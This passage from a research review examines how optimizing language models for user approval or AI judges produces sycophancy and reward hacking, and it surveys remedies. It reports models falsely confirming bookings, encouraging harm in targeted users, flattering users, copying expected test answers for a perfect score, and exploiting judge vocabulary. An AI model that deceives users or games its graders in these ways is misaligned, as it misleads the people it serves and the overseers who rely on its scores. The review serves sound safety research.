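In the studies described so far, researchers chose the judge and could measure its mistakes. Companies also optimize deployed products for approval, and some have published accounts of what went wrong. These accounts show that the pressure to win approval exists in practice, but not how often it caused a wrong answer to be accepted, since none of those below gives the number of accepted wrong answers before and after the optimization.

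### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

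According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no weights or scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

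A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.58 to 0.50. If it has 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.60 to 0.56.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process didn't test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

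The user trial was a weak check on this update because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training reward. Users who reward agreement in training will also reward it in a trial, so a good result was likely whether or not the model had improved.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when user trials look good.

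### What simulated users taught a model

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model can learn from this kind of feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, they trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses examples labeled good or bad and does not need paired comparisons.

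In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip.

The false confirmation is a convincing wrong answer. If the model words it exactly like a true one, even a careful user cannot tell the two apart. Only outside information, such as a missing ticket, can reveal the error, and by then the user has already rated the response.

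Another scenario involved people who wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence. The team varied the share of users who would reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with one of these users ($0.98^{100}\approx 0.13$). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

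The team also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out training conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much in the conversations about harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the total. The safety data did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.

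Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour increase in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But they chose scenarios where they expected such behaviour and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward it. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit users who reward harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training, but not how many real users would reward it. GPT-4o-mini also measured most of the behaviours, so the results after filtering may miss the same subtle harm that the filter missed.

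### A leaderboard entry built for voters

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second. Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd.

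LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, with the prompts, answers and votes. That version's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoji. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the public version to the leaderboard and said it was updating its policies. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets, and attributed reports of uneven quality to services that were still adjusting their software.

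The Decoder notes that many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score, so the fall from 2nd to 32nd may exaggerate the difference between the two versions. The versions could also differ in more than style. When LMArena corrected for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped only from 2nd to 5th. A further LMArena analysis also corrected for emotional tone and emoji, and the model again lost places.

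None of this shows whether voters accepted more wrong answers, since some may have had good reason to prefer a longer explanation. Researchers could find out by checking the published answers to factual and mathematical questions and comparing how often the winning and losing answers were correct.

### Best-of-n with whole models

A company can also apply best-of-n to models instead of answers, by entering several versions under false names and publishing only the one that voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March.

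To test how much scores vary by chance, the team entered two identical copies of one of its models, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. That is true, but a company can exploit noise by choosing the best of many scores. Each copy's interval extended roughly 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points. The highest of 27 equally good entries would lie about two standard deviations above their average, so luck alone would add roughly 20 points. On the Elo scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

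Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest larger gains, but their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena rightly points out that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues had to assume. LMArena itself estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and adds that new votes shrink the effect.

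New votes gradually remove luck from a score. If the score behaves like an average of all votes, 2,000 lucky votes from testing followed by 2,000 fresh ones would leave about half of the original excess. If a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes. But fresh votes can't correct for a taste that voters share. If voters favour emoji in testing, they will favour emoji after the release too, and the extra votes will only make the score more precise.

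LMArena says private testing is good because it helps developers find their best model. It denies favouring large companies and says any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. Willison objected that LMArena's first replies didn't address the central complaint that developers can leave their lower scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score and limit how many versions a developer can test privately. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

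The study also measured what a developer could gain from training on the leaderboard's data. The team fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and varied the share of arena data.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard, and MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test with an answer key. Approval on ArenaHard doubled while accuracy on MMLU stayed about the same, but the two tests contain different questions, so the ArenaHard answers may have improved in ways that MMLU doesn't measure. The votes also came from a language model (GPT-4o) rather than people, as LMArena notes.

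### An agent that learned its grader's vocabulary

The same problem can occur in automated systems without human voters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of work with AI agents that reviewed contracts and code. A second language model, the optimizer, rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score. For contract clauses, part of that score came from a judge that compared the agent's explanation with one written by a human reviewer.

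The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer exploited this by instructing the agent to open every explanation with a set passage full of them. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses.

Wahi attributes the whole gain to wording, but some of the newly accepted explanations may have been correct, because the same type of judge had also been rejecting sound explanations that lacked its preferred phrase. The contract-clause test sets were also small, with fewer than 20 cases each. At that size, 23.1% and 80.0% can't have the same denominator (they fit 3 of 13 and 12 of 15), so they probably cover different sets of explanations.

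In an earlier setup, agents had access to files of old test results that included the expected answers, and copied them. This gave them a perfect score on 47 contract cases. Without the files, the same agent scored 68.1%. The copying came to light because one case was defective. Passing it required reporting a harmless full stop as a serious violation, which no honest answer would do.

### Six attempts to repair a judge

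Wahi also tried to improve a judge by rewriting its instructions. This judge rated the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5, and the goal was to match reference ratings. In an early attempt, the optimizer replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned no usable ratings, and the software filled in a 3 each time. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the placeholder as an improvement.

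Six later rounds produced these results. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for similar leaks in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
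| 6 | Reasons before the score, not after it | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the scoring guide doesn't work but changing the order of the output does, because a judge that has already given a score tends to defend it. The first claim fits the data, since the judge's results stayed about the same after four rewrites. The second depends on very few cases. The 9.3 percentage point gain Wahi reports for the last round is relative to round 5, the worst of the six. Compared with the original instructions, the gain is 5.6 points, or three directories. Each round ran only once, although repeated runs of an unchanged test usually differed by no more than one case.

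Senior engineers provided the reference ratings for 15 of the directories, and a language model adjusted to agree with them provided the other 39. A judge could therefore match most of the reference ratings by making the same mistakes as that model.

The judge's results on the smaller set used for tuning were also misleading. It matched the ratings for 80% of the 15 directories used to adjust its instructions, but with the same instructions it matched only 51.9% across all 54. If it matched the same 12 of those 15 in both tests, it matched 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%.

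## Trials of judges that resist optimization

Developers can try to make a judge harder for a generator to exploit by combining several judges, training the judge on outputs that fooled it, retraining it as the generator improves, or continually changing what it rewards. A judge that rejects every known bad output may still accept undiscovered ones. To test a repair properly, researchers therefore have to optimize a generator against the repaired judge and check the results with something more reliable.

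### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If their weaknesses differ, a generator that exploits a flaw in one will do little to raise its scores from the others.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this idea with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They trained five smaller reward models on identical data, so that only the random seeds differed. In some experiments they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree about that much. They combined the five scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

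$$R=\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_5)-\lambda\,\text{variance}(R_1,\dots,R_5)$$

Suppose four reward models give a bad answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 6. Its average is 2, so averaging would choose it over a decent answer that all five score at 1.5. Its lowest score is 1 and its penalized score (with $\lambda=0.5$) is 0, so both cautious rules would choose the decent answer. If all five models give the bad answer 6 points, every rule would choose the bad answer.

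In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In PPO training, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no visible loss in performance, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

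Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose one of the same 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

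Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest reward models chose among summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the unoptimized generator 90.0% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with separate fine-tuning and 85.3% with a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons. The team found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning when it instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data, as the judge.

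Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent five patterns that Eisenstein and colleagues found by reading outputs. For example, the share of assistant answers that contained a list rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Summarizers trained for factual consistency wrote shorter texts with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors. All the members of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, so the reward models had not simply learned a preference of the raters. The team suggests that disagreement among reward models is useful for answers like those in their training data, but that the models can all make the same mistake about answers far from it.

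Pretraining each reward model separately also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs much less, in which one reward model has three output layers that each give a score. This design reduced overoptimization compared with a reward model that gives a single score. But the three scores come from the same network, so they are likely to share even more errors than separately fine-tuned models do.

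### Why voting fails when judges share errors

Zhou explains the weakness of voting with a simple model. Each wrong answer has some degree of plausibility $s$, and judge $i$ accepts it with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as plausibility rises. Even if the judges make their decisions independently once $s$ is fixed, a group of $k$ judges satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{all } k \text{ accept a wrong answer}]\ge \mathrm{FPR}_1\times\dots\times\mathrm{FPR}_k$$

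where $\mathrm{FPR}_i$ is judge $i$'s false-positive rate over all wrong answers. The right-hand side is the rate for judges with fully independent errors. The two sides can be far apart. Suppose that three judges each accept 95% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of the others, and that training raises the share of plausible ones from 10% to 80%.

| Wrong answers accepted | Before training | After training |
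|---|---|---|
| By one judge | 18.5% | 78% |
| By at least two of three | 12% | 80% |
| By all three | 8.7% | 69% |
| By all three, if errors were independent | 0.6% | 47% |

A majority vote of three judges does better than a single judge before training and slightly worse afterwards. Requiring all three to accept an answer still rejects some wrong answers, but only a few. Zhou proves a limit on every voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection. As wrong answers become more plausible, no such rule accepts fewer of them, and if every judge is nearly certain to accept an answer, the group is nearly certain to accept it too.

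Assuming that one quantity drives all the verdicts is a simplification, but it fits the self-training experiment described earlier. After training, judges from three model families all accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not all accepted before. For 117 of these, none had accepted the generator's answer before training. Adding a judge helps only if it rejects errors the others accept, for instance because it runs a program or commits to its own answer first.

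Gupta and Joshi describe a voting method that estimates the judges' shared errors and corrects for them. It beat a majority vote on most benchmarks and stopped two of the empty replies that fool many judges. Nobody has yet trained a generator against it.

### Training reward models on their own failures

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a generator to attack a reward model and then used its outputs to repair that reward model. The attacker needs two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second one, $R_2$. If the target scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers to that question, the attacker earns

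$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)$$

with $\lambda$ usually above 1. Otherwise it earns much less. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the target likes and the second reward model strongly dislikes. The team kept only answers on which the two disagreed far more than usual, and paired each with an ordinary answer labelled as the better one. It added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

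Before the repair, the attack succeeded on all 128 questions in a test with a gold reward model. For each question, it produced an answer that the target scored above average and the gold model scored about two standard deviations below average. Ordinary training, continued for three times the best number of steps, produced such answers for 1.3% of the questions. The attack also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to text without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

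The team then trained new generators against the repaired reward models, which is the right kind of test. Reward hacking appeared after three times as many training steps as with conventional reward models. This is a real gain, but the repair only delayed hacking.

The attack is also badly suited to finding convincing wrong answers. If $\lambda=2$, random text that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the second reward model gives the attacker a reward of 7. A convincing error that scores 2 on both gives it −2. The attacker therefore learns to avoid errors that both reward models miss, and those errors never enter the new training data. Such errors would also be difficult to label. The team could assume without checking that the attacker's outputs were worse than ordinary answers, which is safe for random text but not for a tidy proof with one false step.

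Later work on language-model judges had similar success with crude errors. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on the short strings that fooled it, then trained small generators against the repaired judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average number of wrong answers the judge accepted per run fell from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The small generators hadn't found these strings, but a stronger generator might.

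### Prover–verifier games

A *prover–verifier game* trains the judge (the *verifier*) on errors that a generator (the *prover*) has written to be convincing. Anil and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 and tested it on small classification problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to grade-school mathematics, using models from the GPT-4 family. The prover was larger than the verifier.

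Each round has two steps:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the generators of earlier rounds and use the answer key to mark them right or wrong. The judge learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The judge stays fixed while the generator trains with reinforcement learning. For each problem, its instructions tell it to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful role earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the judge, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that do so.

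The next round starts with a judge trained on the latest sneaky solutions. Let $v$ be the judge's score, from 0 to 1, and let $q$ be 1 if the solution's correctness matches the role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward must rank every solution with $q=1$ above every solution with $q=0$, and must rise with $v$ when $q=1$. The formula $q(1+v)$ does both. A wrong solution that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 1.9 in the sneaky role and 0 in the helpful role, where a wrong solution gets 0 whatever its score. The main difference from ordinary training against a judge is that the generator in the helpful role can't get a reward by fooling the judge with a wrong solution, because the answer key decides whether it gets any reward.

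Over the rounds, the judge became harder to fool, even with attacks it had not trained on. The helpful generator solved more problems, but fewer than a generator trained only for correctness, whose solutions were hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

The team also asked people to judge solutions under a time limit. As training progressed, people became more accurate on helpful solutions and less accurate on sneaky ones. The drop supports the claim that optimizing against a machine judge can make wrong answers more convincing to people, and it doesn't depend on the shortened passages that complicate the study by Wen and colleagues. However, training rewarded the sneaky role for being wrong, so this is the intended kind of sophistry.

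The people did not get the judge's training, so the method protects them only if the generator stays in its helpful role. The same model plays both roles, and only its instructions differ. The method also requires an answer key, so its practical value depends on whether the clearer writing and the more robust judge carry over to questions without one. The experiment did not test this. The judge is also robust only against generators like those in the game, and a much stronger one might still fool it.

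*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the generator's job between a solver, which learns only to find correct solutions, and a translator, which rewrites them in a form that a weaker judge can check. The study reports stable training without the loss in accuracy. The translator has to be faithful to the solver, so the accuracy of the final text still depends on how often the solver is right.

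### Retraining the judge without an answer key

Mathematical proofs have no answer key that could be used to retrain a judge. Shao and colleagues first trained DeepSeekMath-V2's judge on mathematicians' grades, but as a generator improves, the errors in its proofs become subtler, and grading those proofs by hand takes a long time. They therefore used more computation to check the new, harder proofs and trained the judge further on the resulting labels. The finished system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

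Repeated checking produces better labels than a single check if the judge catches an error at least some of the time. If the judge notices a flaw in 20% of its readings and the readings are independent, 16 readings have a 97% chance of catching it at least once. If it notices the flaw in only 1% of readings, the chance is 15%. A flawed proof that survives all the checks can enter the training data labeled as correct, and retraining then reinforces the mistake. Olympiad scores show that the generator became very capable, but they don't measure the share of proofs accepted by the judge late in training that were flawed.

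### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues kept the judge unchanged but left a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the score at every training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were still comparable. The judge still graded every criterion, so the method required no extra judging.

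Leaving out criteria at random is meant to make shortcuts less dependable. Suppose one answer leads the group because it satisfies a single criterion worth 10 points, and another leads by the same amount because it satisfies ten criteria worth 1 point each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 5 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 5 and the second about 1.6. A trick that satisfies one valuable criterion therefore gives a much noisier training signal than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

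The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter generator, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. All figures come from benchmarks that the generator did not train on, and the last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Task | Criteria ignored | Highest gold score | Late gold score | Late proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
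| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, the gold score fell by about 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about 10 points higher than the late average of the best dropout run. A developer needs a gold judge to find that peak, but using it every 20 steps, as this team did, would be enough.

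The medical gains are too small to be convincing. Nearly every setting had only one run, but the team ran the 4-billion-parameter medical generator twice with half the criteria ignored. Its late gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so only one run showed a gain. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science are larger than the 3-point difference between these runs, but they also come from single runs. For the smallest generator (1.7 billion parameters), dropout slightly widened the gap on medical questions.

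Some rubrics state the same requirement several times, and ignoring one copy leaves the others in force. If each of three copies has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored together only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups similar criteria and ignores them as a unit. It raised late gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain comes from the medical setting with two runs. In the other pair of runs there, Block Dropout was 1.1 points behind.

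None of this makes the judge better at telling whether an answer meets a criterion. At step 600, with half the criteria dropped, GPT-4o-mini still credited 38% of medical criteria and 35% of scientific ones that the gold judge rejected, compared with 42% and 43% without dropout. If a judge is too lenient about nearly every criterion, a generator can exploit whichever ones remain.

### Costs and missing tests

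| Remedy | Main extra cost | Errors in the trial | Result of optimizing against the repaired judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | Several reward models, ideally with separate pretraining | General loss of quality | Less overoptimization, but shared errors remained |
| Bukharin and colleagues' retrained reward models | An attacking generator and two rounds of retraining | Low-quality, unusual text | Hacking took three times as long to appear |
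| Li and colleagues' retrained judge | A search for strings and fine-tuning | Empty or very short answers | No collapse with a very small generator |
| Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge | 20,000 labelled fragments | Empty or very short answers | Not tested |
| Prover–verifier game | Repeated training of both models, and an answer key | Convincing wrong solutions | The judge became harder to fool each round |
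| Rubric Dropout | Almost none | Criteria credited wrongly | A slower decline |

Zhao and colleagues' judge has not been tested on a generator trained against it, and Li and colleagues' repaired judge has been tested only on weak such generators, with 0.5 billion parameters.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable wrong acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Their survey mostly covers tasks with answer keys or program tests. In the trials of ensembles and Rubric Dropout, a stronger model decided whether the remedy had worked, so any errors it shared with the judges being tested could have gone unnoticed. Only the trials of the prover–verifier game and Zhou's commit-first judge involved convincing errors that an answer key could expose, and both relied mainly on grade-school mathematics. No trial described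 here measured how many convincing errors people accept in medical advice or research summaries after a generator has trained against the repaired judge.
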